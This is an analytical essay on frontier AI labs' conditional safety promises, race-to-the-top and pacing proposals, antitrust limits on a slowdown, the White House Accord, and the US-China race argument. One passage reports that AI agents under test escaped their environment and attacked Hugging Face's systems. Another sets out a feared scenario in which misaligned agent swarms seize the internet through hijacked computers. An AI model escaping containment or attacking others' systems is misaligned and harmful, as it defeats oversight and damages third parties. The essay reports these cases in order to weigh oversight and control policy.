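Suppose also that each lab considers its safeguards worth keeping only if they reduce the risk by at least 5 percentage points. If Lab B keeps its safeguards, Lab A's safeguards reduce the risk from 10 to 1 per cent, so Lab A keeps them. If Lab B relaxes its safeguards, Lab A's safeguards reduce the risk only from 12 to 10 per cent, so Lab A relaxes them too.

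Now suppose Lab A wrongly concludes that Lab B has relaxed its safeguards. Lab A relaxes its own, expecting to raise the risk from 10 to 12 per cent, but actually raises it from 1 to 10. Lab B notices and relaxes too, which raises the risk to 12 per cent and makes Lab A's belief true. Each lab can now correctly say that restoring its own safeguards would reduce the risk by only 2 points, even though their decisions together have added 11.

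An unconditional promise from Lab A would have prevented this. The labs are in an assurance game, so Lab B would keep its safeguards if it were sure that Lab A would never relax its own.

The same promise would fail against a less cautious rival. Suppose Lab B keeps its safeguards only if they reduce the risk by at least 10 points. They never reduce it by more than 9, so Lab B relaxes them whatever Lab A does. Lab A would then lose customers to Lab B while reducing the risk by only 2 points. Anthropic wanted to avoid this kind of exploitation. Whether it was right to drop its promise therefore depends partly on how cautious its rival is.

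OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay above its rival's would stop the decline if labs judged one another accurately, but it can fail if they underestimate one another. Suppose two labs' safeguards both start at 90 on a 100-point scale, each lab aims to stay 5 points above the other, and each underestimates the other by 20 points. Lab A thinks Lab B is at 70 and drops to 75. Lab B then thinks Lab A is at 55 and drops to 60. Lab A next drops to 45 and Lab B to 30, and each believes throughout that its own safeguards are stronger.

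Mistakes in this direction are plausible, since a lab knows its own precautions in detail but sees only what its rivals disclose. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its three situations applies. If a lab announced each adjustment, as OpenAI promised to do, a rival could correct a mistake, but other labs would also learn that they might now relax their precautions too.

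The wording of a conditional promise also determines who has to move first. Under its 2024 footnote, Anthropic would keep its safeguards until a rival proved careless. The second promise in its 2026 policy applies only once Anthropic has strong evidence that its rivals are careful. If every lab made only the second kind of promise, each could wait for the others, like the players in the development-race experiment who start Unsafe and then copy each other. Anthropic's plan to publish evidence of its own precautions partly solves this problem, because it gives rivals with similar promises a reason to act.

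### The race to the top

Anthropic also hopes to change its rivals' behavior through the "race to the top" that Amodei describes in his November 2026 essay. A careful company can publish safety techniques for others to adopt and risk analyses that help the public oversee the whole industry. Responsible practices also attract talented staff, whom other companies want to hire.

Amodei says he has deliberately used recruitment to interest other companies in responsible practices. Many people joined Anthropic because of some such practice, which he calls X. When one of them accepts an offer, he asks them to "tell the companies you turned down that you chose Anthropic because of X". After a few candidates have done this, he says, those companies nearly always take much more interest in X. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

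The mechanism is believable, because AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. But the evidence for it is Amodei's recollection, and he does not name a practice or a company that changed. A rival could also satisfy candidates by announcing a practice without carrying it out well.

Amodei admits "a real tension" in the strategy, because it works best for a lab in the lead, but leading also speeds up the field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the approach and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

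Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is running two races and draws its competitors into both. They copy some of its precautions, but they also hurry towards superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he thinks the result is bad for the world overall. He also points to Amodei's concession that the strategy works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. Mowshowitz likes the recruiting method but worries that candidates may praise X just to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about what matters to recruits.

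Amodei and Mowshowitz disagree mainly about how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small. If so, spreading good practices could be worth some acceleration. If nobody yet knows how to control such systems, copying the best lab's precautions will not be enough, and the lost time matters more. But Mowshowitz's point about second place applies in both cases. To justify leading, Amodei needs to show that the extra influence is worth the extra speed, and he offers no estimate of either.

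### What has spread between labs

Safety frameworks are the best evidence for a race to the top. OpenAI published one three months after Anthropic did, and Google DeepMind published one eight months after. Anthropic says both are broadly similar to its own. Some companies have also added automated filters against bioweapon requests that resemble Anthropic's. California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish frameworks, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* supports the view that the voluntary versions served as a foundation for these rules.

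Anthropic's example is only part of the reason other labs wrote safety frameworks. Its 2023 policy drew on an approach that the nonprofit ARC Evals (now METR) was already developing, and on proposals from several governments. In May 2024, developers also made safety commitments to governments at a summit in Seoul. The other labs might have written frameworks without Anthropic, though perhaps later.

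Demanding commitments have fared worse. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, also ruled out further development of models above a certain level of risk, so a firm limit spread at first. But by April 2025 all three labs had allowed themselves to relax their commitments if others were careless. Anthropic's policy has no equivalent of OpenAI's promise to step aside. Labs have at times failed to do even something as easy as publishing a safety report at launch, as happened with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

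Amodei's recruiting mechanism would produce much the same pattern. A company can publish a framework or build a filter fairly cheaply, and job candidates can easily see the result. Keeping a promise to stop training could cost billions of dollars, and candidates have no way to know whether the company would do it.

Exceptions may spread between labs too. Anthropic introduced its exception for careless rivals in October 2024, and DeepMind and OpenAI published theirs within the next six months. The timing doesn't prove that either lab copied Anthropic, since all three faced the same competition. But if a careful lab can raise standards elsewhere by example, it can also make it easier for others to lower theirs when it weakens its own policy. GovAI feared that other developers would use the 2026 revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

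## The 2026 attempt to slow down together

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because it did not want to stop while its rivals carried on. Over the following months, it and the other leading labs looked for a way to slow down at the same time. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already suggested that developers could agree to limit how much frontier capability grew each year, with a new international organization to back the agreement.

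### A warning and a petition

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* used public benchmarks and unpublished company data to argue that AI was already speeding up AI development. Anthropic wrote that recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable, but might come sooner than most institutions were ready for. OpenAI argued the same month, in a blueprint for federal legislation, that democratic processes should decide the pace of AI rather than any single lab.

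In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to deliberately slow AI development across the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon.

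The statement asks for the ability to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. Fortune (2026) called its language careful and slightly vague. In objections collected by The AI Daily Brief, some critics complained that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop on its own. A single lab could stop, but it would then be pacing while everyone else raced, which gives it the worst payoff in both games described earlier.

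John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. This is a good reason in an assurance game, since a public list of names can reduce the labs' doubts about one another. But signing required very little of these people, so players in either game might have done it.

### OpenAI's pauses and a resignation

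That same month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, slowed its other development and suspended work on its next model, Astra, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight. The interruption can't have been very long, because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September.

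Three days after that release, Pachocki wrote in an essay, "An Alien Mind", that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Two days later, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon said he was leaving the company rather than contribute to its race with OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

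Coxon's resignation is better evidence of sincerity than a signature, since he gave up his job. It probably did little to slow Anthropic, which can hire someone else.

In September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost", according to *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman published in November. This was either a second pause or an extension of the earlier one. Altman and Brockman gave no figure for the cost and did not say how long the pause lasted, but they said that OpenAI increasingly had to make such decisions without knowing whether other labs had comparable standards.

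### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, he thought that a swarm of agents as badly aligned as OpenAI's, but more capable, could cause a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers.

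Amodei had seen little point in the pause proposed in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He thinks researchers can learn this from today's models. He believes labs could greatly reduce the risk if they gained an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability and spent that time on alignment.

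His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

The first step is for each lab to host outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees. They would check that the lab kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training methods and its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. This step addresses hidden progress, since a lab can't reassure its rivals that it is pacing itself if nobody outside can see what it is training.

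In the second step, labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. Holland & Knight explain that the limits could apply to the computing power used in training, the design of training runs or the use of AI to improve AI. The same limits would bind every lab, which is meant to prevent rivals from defecting. But an agreement between competitors to hold back may be illegal, and Amodei acknowledged in a footnote that some forms of it would need government mediation or a waiver of antitrust law.

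The third step extends coordination to authoritarian governments, chiefly China's, as far as possible. It addresses defection by developers not bound by American rules and the difficulty of checking what they do. The White House's main objection to a slowdown is that China would not join.

Evaluators alone might be enough in an assurance game, but a prisoner's dilemma also requires penalties. In the earlier example of that game, racing always earns a lab 1 point more than pacing, so a penalty of more than 1 point would make pacing the better choice if the authorities caught every lab that raced. If they caught only half, the penalty would have to be more than 2 points. The first step and an enforceable limit therefore support each other, because better inspection allows a smaller penalty to work.

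### Nine hours of agreement

Leaders of the other labs responded quickly. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. He had stayed out of previous industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed 90 minutes later, and that evening Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed work.

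The four men committed to much less than they agreed on. Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). The posts by Musk and Hassabis, as Berkowitz quotes them, contain no specific promise. None of the four announced a limit on how much computing power his company would use or when it would train its next model.

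David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by companies to make regulation serve their own interests.

### Why a pact might be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed not to train a model above a certain size before next July. Their customers would wait longer for better models, and each company could keep selling its old model without worrying that the others would release a better one. A court might see this as much like three oil companies agreeing to pump less oil.

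Courts treat the clearest agreements to restrict output as illegal regardless of the reasons for them. In less clear cases, they apply a "rule of reason" and compare how much an agreement helps and harms competition. Holland & Knight warns that a safety argument would probably not save a pacing agreement that a court put in the first category. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a safety argument from a society of engineers, which claimed that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous structures.

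A lab can still lawfully slow down by itself, but this is the form of restraint that rivals can most easily exploit. Exchanging promises to slow down might prevent that exploitation, but could expose the labs to legal action. Holland & Knight think labs would face less legal risk if they invested jointly in safety research and each set its own timetable, but this leaves out the part of Amodei's second step that would slow the race.

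Even talking about a slowdown now carries legal risk. By September 20, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint draws on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. Endorsing the same essay on the same day falls well short of a secret agreement, and the suit may well fail. But labs in an assurance game need to tell one another that they are willing to hold back, and the suit gives their lawyers a reason to advise against saying so.

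*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by early October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with such an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the companies would be protecting themselves from competitors. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes Amodei's own request as narrow, limited to coordination on safety, but reports that lawmakers and smaller technology companies had doubts about it too.

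Several officials think the labs don't need an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any frontier lab with a concern and pointed to a 2014 policy under which companies can share information about cyberattacks. But as Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains, that policy covers technical warnings and defences, and does not necessarily settle whether competitors may coordinate their pace or release dates. Kanter and Woodward are probably right about most joint safety work, but their remarks do not resolve the harder question of whether labs may agree to limit their speed.

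An American waiver would also leave European law in place, and Constantin notes that Europe has nobody who could grant one.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the Trump administration's term for AI. Under the Accord, each company should have four layers of control, as set out in Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

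1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well they are aligned, both in training and in use. They should also stop models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the process and receives the reports.

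The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The Accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it names no common auditor or testing method. The text, quoted at length in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, leaves open the possibility of turning the steps into law.

None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. The Accord therefore avoids the worst antitrust problem, but a company can comply fully while still racing. The outside auditors only partly address hidden progress, because they report to the company's own board and a competitor may learn nothing from them.

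According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Amodei told reporters the Accord was "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

The signatories set their first deadlines at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on December 3.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
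| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have a board committee meet to review compliance |

Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. So each company could meet every deadline in the table before any outside audit was finished.

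### Five principles for a law

In his second essay, published on November 30, Amodei turned from voluntary coordination to legislation. He proposed five principles for regulating companies whose models are at or near the frontier. *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) gives the fullest summary of them.

| Principle | What the law would require | Main obstacle addressed |
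|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assessments before training, internal use and release, and public reports of serious incidents | Hidden progress |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or approved outsiders, with power to block training, internal use or release | Defection, and hidden progress |
| Embedded evaluators | Access like an employee's for independent evaluators | Hidden progress |
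| A speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of about 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to improve the next generation | Defection |
| Pacing by capability | Power to block models that reach set capability levels without matching safeguards | Defection |

All five would also avoid the antitrust problem, because each lab would be obeying the law rather than making an agreement with its competitors. A law would bind even labs that refused to join a voluntary pact. The first two principles also cover models that a lab uses internally but does not release.

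The speed limit is the most direct attempt to slow recursive self-improvement. A model built with another model's help would have to wait before it could help build a successor. A 60-day wait would allow at most about six of these cycles a year, and a 90-day wait about four, however capable the models became. Anthropic is already trying out a 14-day version, which would allow up to 26. This is a useful trial of the procedure, but it will hardly slow a lab that takes months to build each generation.

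Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in many areas. He would also keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the rules.

OpenAI's November statement, published a few hours later, supports a similar approach. Labs would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI would base these thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It proposes that the test for passing the first threshold focus on whether people can still monitor the model. The company published its own perplexity results to encourage others to adopt the measure.

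Perplexity has serious weaknesses as the basis for a common rule. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between labs and don't reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A lab could therefore make its models much more capable through the kind of training that produced o1 and R1 without seeming to near a threshold. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code. OpenAI would use other tests alongside perplexity, which might close some of these gaps, but it didn't specify who would enforce the thresholds.

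### What has changed since September

| | Done by early December | Promised or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators | Six companies will hire auditors by December 31 |
| Training | OpenAI paused its most capable models in September; Anthropic postponed its next model | Anthropic will wait longer if its safety work is not ready |
| Self-improvement | Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait | A legal wait of 60 to 90 days |
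| Joint limit on pace | None announced | Amodei's second step; OpenAI's thresholds |

The clearest change is that Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January. Amodei said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no particular incident had caused the decision. Mynavi News reports that small-scale research continues, and that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others.

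Amodei called a delay of at least six weeks "substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, but the delay is much less significant given the speed of recent progress. The nonprofit evaluator METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if Anthropic lost six full weeks of progress, a year at that pace would bring about 1.8 times as much improvement as the year before.

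Outsiders also have to trust Anthropic's account of the original schedule. Large projects often slip, and a company whose training run was late anyway could describe the delay as caution. The transfer of staff makes that less likely here, and embedded evaluators could settle the question in future cases.

Releases show less sign of slowing. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates OpenAI's halt of the GPT-6.1 Astra rollout to September 28. But the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing frontier models in the autumn, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, and said they meant to moderate the pace rather than stop. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary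 on Amodei's plan. Labs had trained or begun training some of these models before September, so the releases are weak evidence of whether training has slowed since. Any effect of a delay that began in November would appear in 2027.

Fundraising shows no sign of slowing either. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public on November 19. In late September, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. A lab that expected a long slowdown would have less need for so much money, though the money raised may not go toward faster development.

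Investors did not seem to punish Anthropic for waiting. Its shares closed almost 16 per cent higher on the day Amodei announced the delay. But this is only one day's trading, and the same essay also gave investors good news, that Claude was helping Anthropic replace software it bought from other companies. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during the day.

### Who would gain from slowing down?

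Many critics think the labs are protecting their own position. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, by the political scientist Karpf (2026), agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom, but objects to the industry policing itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that only large companies could afford to comply with the rules, so new companies would fail.

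The charge is stronger against some of the proposals than others. The five principles cover only companies at or near the frontier, so they would spare most start-ups but burden a challenger just as it caught up. A limit on how fast every lab may improve would tend to preserve the existing order, which suits the leader. A capability threshold would instead help the leader's rivals, who could catch up after the leader had to stop. An antitrust exemption is the most dangerous proposal, because competitors allowed to discuss when to release models could easily use the same meetings to protect their profits.

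The American Conservative also questions the evaluators' independence. It reports that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, receives some funding from Open Philanthropy. That foundation's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei. These ties don't show that METR's findings are biased, and its estimate that Anthropic had doubled its pace was unflattering to a company calling for a slowdown. A more direct conflict of interest arises when a lab pays its own inspector. According to the magazine, Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. The Accord also lets each company choose its auditor.

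Others point to what the companies were doing while they called for restraint. Basu reports that on the day of the Accord, a leaked prospectus showed Anthropic planning for a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman postponed OpenAI's stock offering, saying the company had too much safety work to do, but OpenAI was still seeking private money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts the labs with the scientists who agreed on precautions for DNA research at Asilomar in 1975, and argues that commercial rivals rarely show such restraint.

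The New York legislator Alex Bores accused technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Lobbying is a better test of sincerity than the stock offerings, because a company can need money and still want a common rule. A company that wants every lab to accept outside checks has little reason to oppose a law requiring them, unless it objects to the details or prefers a single federal law.

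A third group of critics thinks pacing falls far short of what the danger requires. Coxon believed that both leading labs were "gambling with our lives", and Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a forced pause and a ban on the most advanced AI. Amodei thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because he believes that labs can build AI safely and that authoritarian states must not build it first. But if Hubinger is right that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, nobody can say whether six weeks, or even the year or two Amodei hopes for, will be enough.

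The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, sets a stricter standard for success. Its *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given country, or worldwide, build AI above a specified level of capability. One lab's delay meets that definition only if no other lab in the same territory reaches the level first. If Anthropic postponed a model it had planned to start in November, Google or OpenAI could build an equivalent one in January, and the frontier would advance just as fast.

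## The argument that slowing down would let China win

An American law could stop Google or OpenAI from overtaking Anthropic if Anthropic slowed down, but the law would not bind a lab in China. Many American officials think this rules out a slowdown. "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. On September 8, 2026, he warned that there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", as Kumari (2026) reported in *AI slow down*.

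Amodei makes a more careful version of the argument. In his September essay, quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would put the world in grave danger. He expects Chinese projects to take alignment risks that American labs are trying to avoid. If those projects escaped disaster, he thinks they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He concludes that democracies can slow down, but only by as much as their lead.

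Both versions depend on four premises:

- China is trying to reach the same goal.
- It would not slow down if the United States did.
- A lead of months could decide which country dominates.
- Racing preserves that lead.

### What China wants

China's leaders want to lead in AI. Xi Jinping said so at a Politburo study session in April 2025, but conceded that China lacked "basic theory and key core technologies", according to Senate testimony by Chhabra (2025).

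A country can try to lead in AI without racing to AGI. The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of "fast follow". China would accept models a year or two behind America's while it spent about a decade catching up in chips. Meanwhile, it would try to get ahead by putting AI into robots, drones and factories. A government that expected superintelligence soon would probably be less willing to accept a two-year gap.

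Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also doubt that China is racing. They see nothing like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and they cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people associated with the United States had constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence.

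Chinese labs are more ambitious than this suggests. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said his company's goal is AGI. The Straits Times reports that US agencies accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and others of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, possibly with the Chinese government's knowledge. Chinese companies also say a shortage of chips is holding them back. In May 2025, a Tencent executive called limited computing resources the "most severe problem", according to CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*. China's labs may therefore be behind because they can't go faster, and their pace is weak evidence of what they would do with more chips.

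The first premise is partly right. Some Chinese companies want to build AGI, but there is little public evidence that the Chinese state has made reaching it first a national goal.

### Would China hold back too?

Nobody knows whether China would agree to slow down, because the United States has never offered to slow down if China does. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development" (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). This was a hostile reading, but Amodei does want to pair a slowdown with tighter limits on selling China chips and chipmaking equipment. China has little reason to join a slowdown meant to keep it behind.

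The two governments did reach some narrower agreements in autumn 2026.

| When | What they agreed |
|---|---|
| September 20, New York | To set up formal talks, the "USA-China AI Dialogues", and meet again in Shenzhen |
| September 24, Washington | To alert each other to serious AI incidents |
| November, Shenzhen | To keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI |

Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit* reported that, after the 12-hour New York session, Bessent said the next step was to define shared protocols for threats such as uncontrollable AI agents and terrorists' use of cyber or biological weapons. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he also expected the two sides to share good practice in testing models before release.

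None of this limits how fast either country develops AI. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Bessent said the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The talks show that China will negotiate about AI risks, but they are weak evidence about whether it would accept a slower pace.

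### What a lead of six months is worth

Estimates of how far China trails the US in AI vary, but many are close to half a year. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the gap at six to seven months. David Sacks, until recently Trump's AI adviser, has said that "every month counts" because the US lead is only six to nine months (quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*).

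The argument holds only if a small lead brings a large advantage. Bauschard points out that a better model does not produce drones by itself. A country also needs minerals, factories, energy and trained engineers, and China is strong in manufacturing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite historical research suggesting that new general-purpose technologies seldom bring quick military dominance. They add that a country falling behind might sabotage the leader's data centres.

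The best reply is that recursive self-improvement could turn a six-month lead into one of several years. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid progress would also make people more likely to lose control of AI, in which case no country would have the advantage. A lead may still be valuable, but it matters most when hurrying is most dangerous.

Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States had to be before it could slow down, and no one had a clear answer. Most policies seemed to assume that a larger lead was always better. By that standard, no lead would ever be large enough for the United States to give up some of it for safety.

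### Whether racing keeps America ahead

Chinese labs move quickly partly because they can train on American models' outputs and adopt methods that American labs have already shown to work. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help China would be 13 to 14 months behind. If American labs slowed down, Chinese labs would have less to draw on and might slow down as well.

Suppose American labs are 6.5 months ahead and work at half speed for a year. If Chinese labs keep going at full speed, the lead shrinks by six months and almost disappears. If Chinese labs slow to three-quarters speed, it shrinks by only three months. American labs could then stay at half speed for 26 months before losing the lead, instead of 13. The three-quarters figure is invented, and nobody has measured the real one. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or on automated research would use up part of the lead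 but probably not all of it.

Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two for alignment work, but a lead of about half a year would not cover that. He believes stricter chip controls could widen the lead over three to five years, according to Kumari. But he also fears that AI agents capable of taking over the internet could arrive within 6 to 12 months. If he is right about the danger, chip controls alone will probably widen the lead too late to give him the time he wants.

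### What chip controls change

The United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI as China, according to 80,000 Hours, but this gives it a lead of only six months. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Heim compares chips to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but it can't make many. Export controls therefore limit how widely China can use AI more than they limit the quality of its best model.

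The gap in chip production is even wider. In Senate testimony in June 2026, Feith, who supports export controls, cited estimates that American companies would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips that year. The estimates for China's Huawei ranged from 62,000 to 160,000, so American output would be at least 43 times Huawei's.

China has also found ways around the controls. Heim reports that Huawei used a proxy company to obtain about 3 million chip components from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Together they provided as much computing power as about a million Nvidia H100s.

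The US government has not always treated its race with China as if every month counted. In 2025, the Trump administration reversed its ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China, partly because Nvidia persuaded it to, according to Rhodium Group. It later allowed sales of the more powerful H200, with conditions. On November 16, 2026, it tightened the rules again, including those on renting chips in overseas data centres. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s anyway, because they were trying to build their own chip industry.

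Stricter controls could give American labs more room to slow down, but they give China more reason to see talk of a slowdown as an attempt to hold it back.

### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is a mistake even for a country that cares only about its own interests. They deny that the contest between states is a prisoner's dilemma. In the last step of their argument, they raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation could make AI safer without increasing the risk of war.

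| | Country B holds back | Country B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country A holds back** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **Country A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is an assurance game. By the same calculation as for two labs, Country A does at least as well by holding back as by racing if the chance that Country B holds back is one third or more. The one-third threshold is just an illustration, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely only on the order of the payoffs.

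Their conclusion depends less on their doubts about whether the winner could dominate than on raising the value of cooperation from 3 to 5. If racing alone were worth 4 instead of 3, this would still be an assurance game, with a threshold of one half. The increase to 5 assumes that cooperation would work, which supporters of racing deny.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that a country's choice affects its rival's. If the United States races, China has more reason to fear American domination and to start racing itself. An American official who assumes China will act the same either way will overlook this risk.

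They are less sure about deterrence. Under a proposal called "mutual assured AI malfunction", states would threaten to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence. This might buy time, but a mistaken attack on a data centre could escalate to nuclear war. The threat would also stop working once developers no longer needed large data centres that others could find.

Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers in a race between states. One is that the United States could lose. Another is war, because a country might attack before its rival's lead became permanent. AI capabilities are harder to count than missiles, so both sides might also believe they could win. Taiwan adds to the risk of war, since it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims the island. The third danger is that hurried developers lose control of superintelligent AI, in which case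 neither country wins.

Rendall and colleagues also criticize a plan that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in 2024. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to build a large lead and then give up part of it for safety. They object that China might not wait peacefully while the United States built its lead, and that an American government might not choose safety once it had one. Amodei's argument is open to the second objection too. The United States already has a lead, and the clearest example of a lab giving up some of it is Anthropic's six-week delay.

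### If China cheats

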